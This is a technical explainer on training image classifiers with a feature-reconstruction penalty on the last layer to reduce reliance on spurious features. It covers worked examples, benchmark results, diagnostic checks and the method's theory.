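# Training classifiers so that their features can be reconstructed from their logits, as a defence against reliance on spurious features

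## Why a classifier can ignore features it has learned

The Feature Reconstruction Regularizer (FRR) is an extra term in the loss function of a neural-network classifier. It grows when the network's logits hold too little information to reconstruct the features they were computed from. Researchers proposed it in 2022 to address a common failure in which a network learns several features that indicate the right answer but relies on the easiest one, and so makes mistakes wherever that feature stops working.

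### Swans, bears and the parts of a network

An image classifier assigns a picture x to one of k classes. In a typical deep network, all the layers but the last form the backbone, which computes a list of m numbers, f(x), that describes the picture. These numbers are the penultimate features. The last layer, the linear head, is a matrix W of m × k weights. It computes a score for each class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the m features. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. In ResNet-18, a common image network, m is 512, so a head for ten classes has 5,120 weights, compared with about eleven million in the backbone.

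"Feature" can also mean, more loosely, a property of the picture itself, such as colour or shape. One property can show up in many of the m numbers or in very few.

Most classifiers are trained by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the weights that give the lowest average loss over the training examples. Every example counts equally, and the objective does not specify which property of the image the classifier should use.

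*Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier trained to distinguish swans from bears. Every swan in the training set is white and every bear is black, but the test images include black swans and polar bears. Colour and shape each separate the training classes perfectly, so a classifier can use either one and make no training errors. Colour is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Shape is a core feature, meaning that it predicts the label wherever people will use the model. Because both features fit the training images equally well, no training method can identify colour as the one to drop without further data. At most, it can make the classifier use shape as well.

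### What average accuracy hides

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose the training set and an ordinary test set of 1,000 pictures both contain a few exceptions. One classifier uses colour and never misreads it. Another uses shape, which is harder to read, and correctly classifies 95% of each kind of animal.

| Group | Pictures | Colour classifier, correct | Shape classifier, correct |
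|---|---|---|---|
| White swans | 480 | 480 | 456 |
| Black bears | 480 | 480 | 456 |
| Black swans | 20 | 0 | 19 |
| Polar bears | 20 | 0 | 19 |
| Average accuracy | | 96% | 95% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 0% | 95% |

The model with the better average accuracy is the wrong one to choose, as worst-group accuracy shows. This is the lowest accuracy in any group when the test pictures are grouped by label and spurious attribute (here, animal and colour). Computing it requires someone to know the spurious attribute and label it.

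Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data from a distribution other than the training one. Measuring it requires no group labels, but the result depends on the distribution chosen. The colour classifier scores 50% on a test set with equal numbers of all four groups, and 0% on black swans and polar bears alone. It might do well on pencil sketches of white swans and black bears, which are also out of distribution, even though its worst-group accuracy on the photographs is still 0%. A good OOD score is therefore weak evidence of good worst-group accuracy unless the shift breaks the spurious correlation.

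Real benchmarks are imbalanced in the same way. Waterbirds, one of the most used, pastes cut-out birds onto land or water backgrounds and asks for the type of bird. Its training set has 3,498 and 1,057 pictures in the two groups where background and bird agree, and 184 and 56 in the two where they do not (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*). A classifier that looked only at the background would get 95% of these pictures right and every picture in the two small groups wrong. Actual ERM networks do somewhat better on their worst group. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports a worst-group accuracy of 57.3%, while Kirichenko and colleagues measured 73.8% on their own regenerated copy of the data. The 16.5-point gap between these two ERM baselines is a good reason to compare methods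 only within one experimental set-up.

Checking accuracy on each group in the training set is no substitute for checking it on held-out data. The models in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) often reached perfect training accuracy on minority groups but did poorly on the same groups in validation and test data, because they had overfitted the few training examples from those groups.

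### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest features that predict the label. Researchers had mostly seen it as a benefit, because it could explain why networks large enough to memorise random labels still generalise. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) investigated its drawbacks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*.

They measure how simple a feature is by the fewest straight pieces a piecewise-linear decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. Fewer pieces mean a simpler feature. If positive examples lie to the right of zero and negative ones to the left, one piece is enough. If the classes alternate along the axis in five bands, which they call a 5-slab, the boundary needs four pieces.

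Shah and colleagues then built 50-dimensional data in which one coordinate was linear and the others were 5-slabs, each sufficient alone for perfect accuracy. They trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on these data. To find out which coordinates a network used, they replaced the values of some coordinates with random draws from other examples, which removes those coordinates' relation to the label and leaves everything else in place. Randomising the linear coordinate reduced the networks' performance to chance. When all the slabs were randomised at once, the networks separated the classes as well as before, and the distribution of their logits hardly changed. The result was the same with up to 249 slabs and a single linear coordinate. The networks had enough capacity to learn the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy on them when trained on the same number of examples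 without the linear coordinate.

The bias can also reduce accuracy on the training distribution. In another experiment, the linear coordinate was noisy and allowed only 95% accuracy, while each of the 7-slab coordinates predicted the label perfectly. The networks still used the noisy coordinate and had a test error of about 5%. A grid search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help.

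Shah and colleagues proved the effect for a network with one hidden layer. On d-dimensional data with one linear and one 3-slab coordinate, gradient descent makes the weights on the linear coordinate roughly √d times as large as those on the 3-slab coordinate, which barely change from their starting values.

Their image version of the test, MNIST-CIFAR, has become standard. Each picture stacks a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset on a photograph from CIFAR-10, pairing a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four convolutional architectures all reached 100% accuracy, and their predictions did not depend on the photograph. Yet GoogLeNet, one of the four, scored 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone.

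The problem persists in newer architectures. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, rebuilt the dataset and trained ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, on it. Test accuracy was 99.85%. It fell to 48.05%, about chance, when the digits were randomised, but stayed at 99.85% when the photographs were randomised.

Zhang and colleagues ran this test as a failure case for their own method, a penalty that pushes networks towards simpler functions. The penalty raised one image model's average accuracy on five shifted versions of the ImageNet benchmark from 53.69% to 55.29%, but on MNIST-CIFAR with randomised digits the transformer still scored only 47.95%. Favouring simpler functions can evidently help with one kind of distribution shift and not another. MNIST-CIFAR is an extreme case, with two classes and a digit that matches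 the label in every training picture.

### When the bias helps and when it harms

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, searched for the activation function, the nonlinearity that each unit applies to its input, that generalised best on each task. For ordinary image classification the search gained little, and when it started from ReLU, the standard choice, it arrived at a function very close to the widely used GeLU. The usual bias towards simple functions seems about right for such tasks. For regression, many tabular datasets and modular arithmetic, the search found irregular activations that produced more complex functions and better accuracy.

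They also tried collages of MNIST and CIFAR images with ten classes. A plain ReLU network did no better than chance on the CIFAR part, but an activation tuned for CIFAR made the network rely on that part more. So the bias towards simple features comes at least partly from the architecture and is not inevitable with gradient descent. But the tuning used validation data in which only the CIFAR part predicted the label, and someone who has only white swans and black bears has no equivalent data. With enough training, the network also went back to relying mainly on simple features.

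The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of a model is L + N·D, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N the number of training examples, and D the number of bits per label that the model wastes compared with perfect knowledge of the label probabilities. A shortcut has a small L and a large D. A robust model has it the other way round, and becomes the cheaper of the two once N exceeds

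(L_robust − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_robust).

Suppose the shortcut model takes 1,000 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per label, while the robust model takes 5,000 bits and wastes 0.1. The learner then switches to the robust model at 10,000 examples. Up to that point, more data makes the learner more robust. Far more data can make it less robust, because learning intricate cues peculiar to the training environments may then save more bits than it adds, and these cues fail elsewhere. Marty and colleagues call simplicity bias a double-edged sword because it blocks complex robust features as well as these intricate cues. In their tests on coloured digits with small watermarks, the predicted switching points correlated with the observed ones at 0.976. The theory assumes that each candidate model uses its own separate set of features, whereas real networks blend them.

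If colour predicts every training label in the swans and bears example, the shortcut wastes nothing, so the formula's denominator is zero. Adding more white swans and black bears will not stop the classifier from relying on colour, so something other than the amount of data has to change.

### Never learned, or learned and unused?

Papers disagree about whether classifiers fail to learn robust features or learn them but give them too little weight, and the right fix depends on which is true. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) describes networks as learning only the simplest features, even when more robust ones are available. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) goes further, claiming that a network in effect forgets the other features when simple ones suffice to fit the training set. Kirichenko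 and colleagues, however, found that networks often learn the core features well but give them too little weight in the last layer. *BiasFlow* (2026) still takes this finding as the starting point for methods that retrain the head.

The conflict arises partly from what people measured. The randomisation tests of Shah and colleagues look at outputs. If the output does not react to the photograph, the backbone may never have learned to tell cars from trucks, or it may have learned to do so while the head gives those features no weight. Only a look inside the network can separate the two cases. The difference matters in practice because missing features require retraining the whole backbone with a different objective or different data, while features that are present but unused might need only a new set of 5,120 weights in the head.

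FRR grew out of an attempt to reconcile the two positions. Sravanti Addepalli, Anshul Nasery, Venkatesh Babu Radhakrishnan, Praneeth Netrapalli and Prateek Jain, of Google Research India and the Indian Institute of Science, released the paper in October 2022 and presented it at ICLR in 2023 under a new title, *Feature Reconstruction From Outputs Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Jain and Netrapalli had also co-written the 2020 paper on simplicity bias. The five researchers hypothesised that backbones learn complex features but also hold many near-copies of the simple ones, which then dominate the head. They added a decoder that tries to reconstruct the penultimate features from the logits alone, and they penalised the head for reconstruction errors. If the logits reflect only colour, the decoder cannot recover the features that encode shape, so the head can lower the penalty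 only by letting shape influence the logits too. The method needs neither group labels nor counterexamples such as pictures of black swans. It starts from a network already trained with ERM, retrains the head with the penalty, and can then fine-tune the backbone.

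## Checking that the last layer is the weak point

Retraining the head with FRR (FRR-L) can help only if the backbone encodes shape and the head makes too little use of it. A few checks on the trained network can show whether this is the case, and they take little compute. Most of them need some examples labelled for the suspected spurious attribute.

### Fit a new head where the cue is useless

The check is to freeze the backbone, discard the head, and fit a new one on data in which the spurious attribute carries no information about the label. If the attribute is colour and the classes are swans and bears, that means as many black swans as white swans and as many black bears as polar bears. If the attribute is easy to edit, like a pasted background, shuffling it among the images has the same effect.

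The next step is to compare the old head, the new head and a whole network trained on such data on a balanced test set. The gap between the two heads is roughly what a better head could recover, and the gap between the new head and the whole network is what the backbone failed to learn. Addepalli and colleagues ran this probe on MNIST-CIFAR-10, a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR, and found both gaps.

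Kirichenko and colleagues turned the probe into a training method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). They keep every held-out example from the smallest group, subsample the other groups to the same size, and fit a logistic regression to the penultimate features. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights removes irrelevant features. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. On four standard benchmarks, this raised worst-group accuracy a great deal:

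| Dataset | Task | Spurious attribute | ERM head | New head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

Most of the benefit of retraining the last layer comes from using group-balanced data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that a new head was no better than the old one when the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set. Refitting the head on ordinary data is therefore not a valid check, because the result will probably be poor whether or not the backbone encodes shape. The probe is also an optimistic guide to how well FRR-L will do, because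 FRR-L trains without balanced data.

The probe also needs a control run on the backbone before it is trained on the task. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) did this for Waterbirds with a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. A new head on that backbone reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%, against 92.9% after the backbone had also trained on Waterbirds. Most of what the new head uses on this benchmark was therefore already in the backbone before ERM training on Waterbirds.

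### Count the features that track each attribute

If the new head does much better, the old one was ignoring the core features. Addepalli and colleagues attribute this to the near-copies of simple features, an explanation they call the feature replication hypothesis. In their illustration, 462 of a ResNet's 512 penultimate-layer features might capture colour and the other 50 shape.

To test for this, one can compute the correlation of each feature with each known attribute and count the features above some threshold. The attributes must vary independently across the pictures. In a training set of white swans and black bears, a feature that tracks colour perfectly also correlates perfectly with shape, so the count would be meaningless.

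Addepalli and colleagues made this count on a version of Coloured MNIST with two handwritten digits, 1 and 5. In training, every 1 has a reddish colour and every 5 a greenish one, with a small overlap between the two colour ranges. In the test set the colours are random. They trained a four-layer convolutional network with 32 penultimate features and a single logit, and called a feature a colour or shape feature if its correlation with that attribute exceeded 90%. They found 26 colour features and 4 shape features. They then measured how strongly each kind correlated with the network's output on the test images, and retrained the head with FRR-L:

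| Head | Colour features, correlation with output | Shape features, correlation with output | Accuracy on training distribution | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.81 | 0.61 | 99.9% | 59.1% |
| FRR-L | 0.71 | 0.65 | 99.6% | 64.9% |

The backbone is the same in both rows, so the gain of 5.8 points comes from the head alone. The test is very small, with one little network, two digits and no error bars. Even the FRR-L head's accuracy is much closer to chance, which is 50%, than to 100%. If the colours are uniform over the ranges Addepalli and colleagues give, only about 3% of the training pictures fall in the overlap, and colour alone would classify about 98% correctly. The 26 colour features are then less surprising than they would be if colour were only weakly correlated with the label, as Addepalli and colleagues describe it.

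Why simple features would be copied across many units is an open question. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reports that the part of the logits due to spurious features converges much faster in training than the part due to core features. Being learned early might let a simple feature spread to more units, but faster learning does not by itself imply copying.

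A related check needs no attribute labels. It computes the correlation between every pair of features and sorts the matrix so that similar features are adjacent. Groups of near-copies appear as blocks, as they did among the 32 features in the Coloured MNIST network. Computing the correlations within each class is better, because any two features that predict the label correlate across classes even if they encode different things. A block shows that many features encode nearly the same thing, but not what that thing is or whether it is spurious.

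### Why the most-copied feature wins

Addepalli and colleagues worked out the effect of copying in a case simple enough to solve by hand. The label y is +1 or −1. Each of two features equals y plus its own noise, uniform on [−0.5, 0.5], so either feature alone separates the classes perfectly. The backbone outputs d copies of the first feature and one of the second.

On separable data like these, gradient descent tends towards the max-margin classifier, which is the linear classifier with the smallest sum of squared weights among those for which y times the score is at least 1 on every example. The hardest examples have every feature at 0.5y. On these, y times the score is half the sum of the weights, so the weights must add up to at least 2. The sum of squares is smallest when this total is spread evenly, which makes each of the d + 1 weights equal to 2/(d + 1). The copied feature therefore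 gets 2d/(d + 1) in total and the other one 2/(d + 1). With five copies the ratio is 5:1, so the head in effect counts the copied feature five times, although the two features are equally informative.

Now suppose the copied feature loses its link to the label and becomes pure noise around zero. For a positive example and d = 5, the score is proportional to 5u + 1 + v, where u and v are the two noise terms. It is positive when u > −(1 + v)/5, which has probability 1/2 + 1/5, so accuracy falls to 70%.

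Noise around zero is a mild failure, however. A black swan has the colour of a bear, not a neutral one. The same arithmetic covers the case where the copied feature points to the wrong class:

| Copies | Ratio of weights | Accuracy, copied feature neutral | Accuracy, copied feature points the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1:1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 2:1 | 94% | 6% |
| 5 | 5:1 | 70% | 0% |
| 10 | 10:1 | 60% | 0% |

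In this example, FRR leads to equal weights however many copies there are, which corresponds to the first row. That is a large improvement, but a classifier that uses both cues equally still does no better than guessing when they conflict, as the last column shows.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, give a more general form of the argument. Whitening is a linear transformation that removes the correlations between features and gives every direction in feature space a variance of one. If v_k is the classifier's weight on direction k after whitening, and λ_k is the variance of that direction before it (an eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix), then the quantity that the max-margin classifier minimises is

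Σ v_k² / λ_k.

The last layer needs only a small weight on a high-variance direction to change the logits substantially. A feature can have high variance because its scale is large or because it is replicated, since copying a feature d times has the same effect as multiplying it by √d, which raises its variance d-fold. The eigenvalues of the feature covariance matrix are easy to compute without labels, and a few very large ones are a sign that the last layer may be relying on a few directions.

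Another test is to refit the head on whitened training features. In the toy example, whitening exactly cancels the effect of the copying and restores equal weights. Holstege and colleagues tried whitening on synthetic data with one core feature, one spurious feature at five times the scale, and many noise features. An ordinary logistic regression relied on the spurious feature and used the noise features to memorise the exceptions. After whitening, worst-group accuracy was nearly perfect as long as there were fewer noise features than training examples. If whitening changes a real network's predictions on the suspect groups, copied features or differences in feature scale were probably part of the problem.

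All this assumes that training gets near the max-margin solution, but Hill and colleagues found that retrained heads approach it extremely slowly on the standard benchmarks. The smallest margin also predicted accuracy on the groups poorly. So I don't expect the 5:1 ratio to hold in a real network, though the preference behind it is more robust.

Holstege and colleagues show that logistic regression with a fixed penalty on the squared weights favours high-variance directions in the same way, even without reaching the max-margin limit.

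### Do core features reach the last layer?

In 2022 several groups reported that networks usually learn the core features even when the training data also contains spurious ones. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds and tested them on birds against a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. Even a network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background reached 94%, compared with only 38.4% on the ordinary test pictures.

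Izmailov and colleagues compared ERM with group DRO, a training method that uses group labels to minimise the loss on the worst group. On Waterbirds, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% and group DRO 90.6%. Fitting a new last layer to each model on balanced data changed these figures to 91.1% and 90%. Across their datasets, no robust training method beat ERM by more than one or two points after this refitting, so the advantage of robust training lay mostly in the last layer.

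Both results depend on ImageNet pretraining, and the control described above makes Waterbirds weak evidence about what ERM learns. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a primary measure of feature learning. On their other datasets, training on the task did improve the features.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) ran the better-controlled experiment in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*. They trained networks with ERM on several visual domains, such as photographs and sketches, and then fitted a new last layer with additional examples from the unseen test domain. This beat the best existing methods by 10 to 15 points and usually came close to training the whole network with the same extra data, though it fell about five points short on a few domains. Fitting a new last layer to the pretrained backbone without the ERM training did not ensure good performance, so in this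 experiment the useful features came from ERM.

Most of the contrary evidence concerns when retraining the last layer fails. Kirichenko and colleagues found one such exception in their own tests on pairs of stacked images, using networks trained from scratch. A new head could classify the harder image with high accuracy if the simple cue was wrong in 1% or 5% of training examples. When the cue was never wrong, a new head still worked for two digits or a digit and a garment, but not for MNIST-CIFAR, where the difference in complexity is greatest. This exception is awkward for FRR because the cue in its motivating example of white swans and black bears is also never wrong.

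Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, offer an explanation based on noise. In their linear model, the best fit to the training data puts a fraction

α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

of its weight on the core feature, where η_core² and η_spu² are the variances of the noise in the relations of the core and spurious features to the label. With equal noise the core feature gets half the weight. If the core noise has twice the standard deviation of the spurious noise, it gets a fifth. A new head then has to amplify this weak signal, and it amplifies the noise from the spurious feature along with it.

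To test the theory, Ye and colleagues flipped labels to add noise and measured how much ERM training improved the accuracy of a refitted head over the pretrained backbone. On stacked digits and photographs, the effect ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12. On Waterbirds, where the background disagrees with the label in 5% of training pictures, training raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points with clean labels, but lowered it with 6% core noise, and by 5.5 points with 10%. The standard Waterbirds benchmark has clean labels, so the best-known evidence for DFR comes from favourable conditions.

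Even when a network has learned the core feature, it may not represent it separately from the spurious one. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to skin-lesion images in which coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%. Activation maps showed that some features responded to the lesion, some to the patch, and some to the lesion unless a patch was present, in which case they responded to the patch. The retrained last layer still used these mixed features, and changing its weights cannot separate the two responses within a single feature. The maps cover only a few examples, and Le and colleagues caution that such maps may be inaccurate.

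If the backbone discards core information before the last layer, giving the head access to earlier layers should help. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, selected features from all layers and fitted a head on balanced data. Compared with DFR, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA and from 67.3% to 69.7% on HAM10000, a set of skin images, but fell from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. The HAM10000 gain is about the size of the variation between runs, and most of the selected features came from late layers. The backbone therefore seems to lose little core information before the last layer on these datasets.

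Earlier layers also carry the spurious cue. *SpurAudio* (2026), a benchmark for sound classifiers that must learn from a few examples, measures the drop in accuracy when background sounds change. In a small convolutional network, classifiers built on the first layer's output already lost 5 to 10 points. This shows that the cue enters early, but a backbone that encodes the background from the first layer can also encode the foreground.

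These results make it reasonable to suspect the head first when the backbone is pretrained, the labels are clean and the training set contains at least a few exceptions to the cue. Without those conditions, the weak point could be either the head or the backbone, so the probe is worth running before anything else.

### If the core feature is missing

If a new head fitted on balanced data also performs badly, FRR-L is the wrong method, because the decoder can only reconstruct what the features already contain. A low reconstruction error doesn't show that the features are adequate, since features that encode only colour are easy to reconstruct.

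The most direct remedy is to add training examples that break the correlation and retrain the backbone. The stacked-image tests suggest that a network can learn the harder feature even when only 1% of examples are exceptions. If no such examples exist, the next thing to try is a better pretrained backbone. Izmailov and colleagues reached 97.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by fine-tuning a large ConvNeXt network with plain ERM and fitting a new head. They found that stronger regularisation did little to improve the features.

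Sometimes the pretrained backbone has the core feature but ERM training destroys it, and the control run will show this. Freeze then Train, a method from Ye and colleagues, is meant for this case. It compresses the pretrained features with principal component analysis, without using labels, and freezes the result as a quarter of the final features. It then trains a second copy of the backbone with ERM to produce the other three quarters. On Waterbirds with 10% core noise, a refitted head reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.4% on these features, against 87.6% on ordinary ERM features. With clean labels, the Freeze then Train features did slightly worse, at 94.5% against 95.0%. In the noisy case, the frozen features alone gave 93.1%, so when labels are that unreliable it may be best not to train the backbone on them at all.

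## Adding the reconstruction term and training the last layer

For a training picture x with label y, the loss that FRR-L minimises is

cross-entropy(Wᵀf(x), y) + λ ‖f(x) − T(Wᵀf(x))‖.

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second, weighted by λ, measures the distance between the true features and the decoder T's reconstruction of them from the logits alone. In the simplest version the decoder is a matrix φ, so T(z) = φz, and the shapes are as follows.

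| Symbol | Meaning | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) | Penultimate features | m × 1 |
| W | Linear head | m × k |
| z = Wᵀf(x) | Logits | k × 1 |
| φ | Linear decoder | m × k |
| φz | Reconstructed features | m × 1 |

For MNIST-CIFAR-10, Addepalli and colleagues used two ResNet-18 backbones, one for the digit and one for the photograph, and joined their outputs into 1,024 features. With ten classes, W and φ each have 10,240 weights. The norm in the second term is either the maximum or the sum of the absolute errors over the features.

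### The procedure

```
train backbone f and its head with cross-entropy      (ERM)
freeze f and discard the head
W, φ ← small random m × k matrices
for each batch of pictures X with labels Y:
    F ← f(X)               one row of m features per picture
    Z ← F W                logits
    R ← Z φᵀ               reconstructed features
    loss ← cross_entropy(Z, Y) + λ · (average norm of the rows of F − R)
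    take one gradient step on W and φ together
keep f and W, discard φ
```

The decoder is used only during training, so it adds no computation when the classifier is used. The training also takes little computation. On MNIST-CIFAR-10, the head trained for 20 epochs, after 500 for the backbone. On DomainBed, a benchmark in which models train on several visual domains and are tested on one left out, the head trained for 3,000 steps (5,000 for the dataset DomainNet), with 32 pictures per step. Without data augmentation, one can compute the features once and store them.

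Retraining the last layer from a random W does little by itself. When Addepalli and colleagues did this with cross-entropy alone, accuracy from the photograph features rose by less than a point. That run is the right baseline for FRR-L because it differs only in lacking the reconstruction term.

Choosing λ is harder. For DomainBed, Addepalli and colleagues drew λ between 10⁻⁶ and 1 and the learning rate between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹, both on a logarithmic scale. They tried eight random combinations for each left-out domain and kept the one with the best validation accuracy on the training domains. This procedure rules out a λ that ruins the classifier, but it may barely distinguish between the others. On MNIST-CIFAR-10, accuracy on the training distribution was 99.86% for the cross-entropy head and 99.88% for the FRR-L head, although the two differed considerably in how they used the photograph.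 For their two-feature toy data, Addepalli and colleagues assumed validation data that resembled the shifted test set, so their choice there doesn't show how to choose λ without such data. A sensible default is the largest λ that doesn't reduce accuracy on the training distribution.

### A forward pass by hand

The toy data from the max-margin example has two copies of the colour feature and one shape feature. One swan (label +1) has the features (1.2, 1.2, 0.8). With a single logit z, its cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−z)), and the linear decoder with the lowest squared error has weight φᵢ = E[z fᵢ] / E[z²] for each feature fᵢ. The table shows the results for this swan with two heads, one that weights colour and shape equally and one that uses only colour. The reconstruction error is the largest absolute error across the three features.

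| | Balanced head | Colour-only head |
|---|---|---|
| W | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Logit | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| φ | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.46) |
| Reconstruction | (1.0, 1.0, 1.0) | (1.2, 1.2, 1.11) |
| Largest error | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Loss at λ = 0.1 | 0.147 | 0.118 |
| Loss at λ = 1 | 0.327 | 0.395 |

The colour-only head reproduces colour perfectly but can only estimate shape from colour. Its largest error averages about 0.33 over the whole distribution, compared with 0.17 for the balanced head. For this swan, λ = 1 is enough to make the balanced head better, but λ = 0.1 is not.

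But that threshold depends on the size of the weights. Multiplying W by 10 and dividing φ by 10 leaves the reconstructions unchanged but reduces both cross-entropies almost to zero. The losses are then about 0.20λ and 0.31λ, so the balanced head has the lower loss at any λ. If training on separable data continued without limit, the reconstruction term alone would therefore determine which of the heads that classify every example correctly is learned. Addepalli and colleagues' result that FRR gives equal weights to copied and uncopied features applies to this limit, because they minimise the reconstruction error subject to correct classification, with no cross-entropy term. Real training runs stop long before this limit, so λ still affects which head they learn.

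### The logits as a bottleneck

The product φWᵀ is an m × m matrix with rank at most k, so a linear decoder's reconstructions all lie in a space of at most k dimensions. With 7 classes and the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, the decoder can recover at most 7 dimensions. The head therefore cannot preserve all the information in the features, and the reconstruction term influences which information it keeps.

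Seven dimensions can still reconstruct many features, because near-copies vary together. One dimension is enough to rebuild 462 colour features, and a second could rebuild 50 features that all track shape. If the head uses several dimensions for colour, the later ones improve the reconstruction very little.

When there are too few logits to preserve every feature dimension, the norm used to measure reconstruction error determines which ones are kept. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) starts from the classical theorem that, under squared error, a linear encoder and decoder with k numbers in between do best by keeping the k directions in which the data vary most. Copying a feature raises the variance of its direction, so squared error is an awkward choice for a method meant to counteract copying.

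Kunin and colleagues also show that bias terms in such a model are equivalent to subtracting the mean from the data. This matters for FRR because ReLU features are never negative and so usually have a large mean. Without a bias in the decoder, one of the seven dimensions may be wasted on reproducing that mean, which is the same for every picture. Centring the features first avoids this.

If k is at least m and W has full rank, the reconstruction term places no further constraint on W. The decoder can invert the head exactly, so φWᵀ is the identity and the error is zero, however little weight W gives to shape. A penalty on W and φ could still favour some of these heads over others. This case includes a language model with 4,096 features and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and a ResNet-18 with 512 features trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. It excludes a ResNet-50 trained on the same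 classes, which has more features than classes.

The reconstruction term can also place little constraint on the last layer when k is small. In neural collapse, a state that networks approach late in training, the features of all pictures in a class converge to the class mean. The training features are then only k distinct points, and a linear decoder can rebuild them from any k × k table of class logits that has full rank. FRR-L may therefore have little effect on a backbone trained for hundreds of epochs. Measuring how much the features still vary within each class would help check for this.

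Addepalli and colleagues compared FRR with the penalty ‖WWᵀ − I‖, which does not depend on the features. Accuracy from the photograph features was 52.87% with this penalty, about the same as with cross-entropy alone. They suggest that the constraint is too strict. Another possible reason is that the penalty does not favour columns of W that use the photograph features. WWᵀ has rank at most 10, so it cannot equal the 1,024 × 1,024 identity matrix, and it is closest when W's ten columns are perpendicular and have length one. Ten columns that all use the digit features can meet that condition as well as any others.

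### The information-theoretic reading

Addepalli and colleagues call the logit layer an information bottleneck. The phrase usually refers to the principle that a good representation keeps only the information needed to predict the label, which conflicts with FRR's aim of keeping enough information to reconstruct the features. When colour alone predicts the label of every training picture, shape is redundant, and a strict application of the principle would discard it. Geiger (2020) reviewed the experiments on this kind of compression in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* and found the evidence that it causes good generalisation less convincing than the evidence that it does not. The conflict is therefore a weak objection to FRR.

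The reconstruction term does have an information-theoretic meaning, which comes from a bound that Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm* (2003), derived for noisy communication channels. Write I(f; z) for the mutual information between features and logits, which is the reduction in uncertainty about f from knowing z. Let q(f | z) be any guess at the distribution of the features given the logits. Then

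I(f; z) = H(f) − H(f | z) ≥ H(f) + E[log q(f | z)],

where H is entropy and E the average over the data. The inequality holds because no guess q can on average give the true features a higher log-probability than the true conditional distribution does. H(f) is constant while the backbone is frozen. If q is proportional to exp(−‖f − T(z)‖ / s) with a fixed width s, then −log q is the FRR penalty divided by s, plus a constant. Lowering the penalty therefore raises the lower bound.

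Choosing a norm amounts to assuming a distribution for the decoder's errors. Squared Euclidean distance corresponds to Gaussian noise, and the sum of absolute errors corresponds to independent Laplace noise on each feature, which makes large errors more likely. Using the largest absolute error corresponds to a density that depends only on the size of that error, so the density's contours are cubes.

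The bound can be loose. Barber and Agakov give a two-dimensional example in which the projection with the lowest squared reconstruction error preserves less information than another projection, so a lower FRR penalty does not guarantee higher mutual information.

A more serious difficulty is that the logits are a deterministic function of the features. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves a lemma for deep networks that the mutual information between a continuous variable and a continuous function of it is infinite.

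Geiger points out that if each of N training pictures has distinct logits, the mutual information is log N. For 50,000 pictures that is 15.6 bits, whether the head uses colour, shape or both, so strictly speaking FRR has nothing to maximise. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) likewise interprets such measurements in deterministic networks only geometrically, as reflecting how far apart the points lie.

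One fix is to add noise to the logits, which makes the information finite. The size of the logits then matters, because noise has less effect on larger logits. Barber and Agakov found that the best weights grow without limit unless something constrains them.

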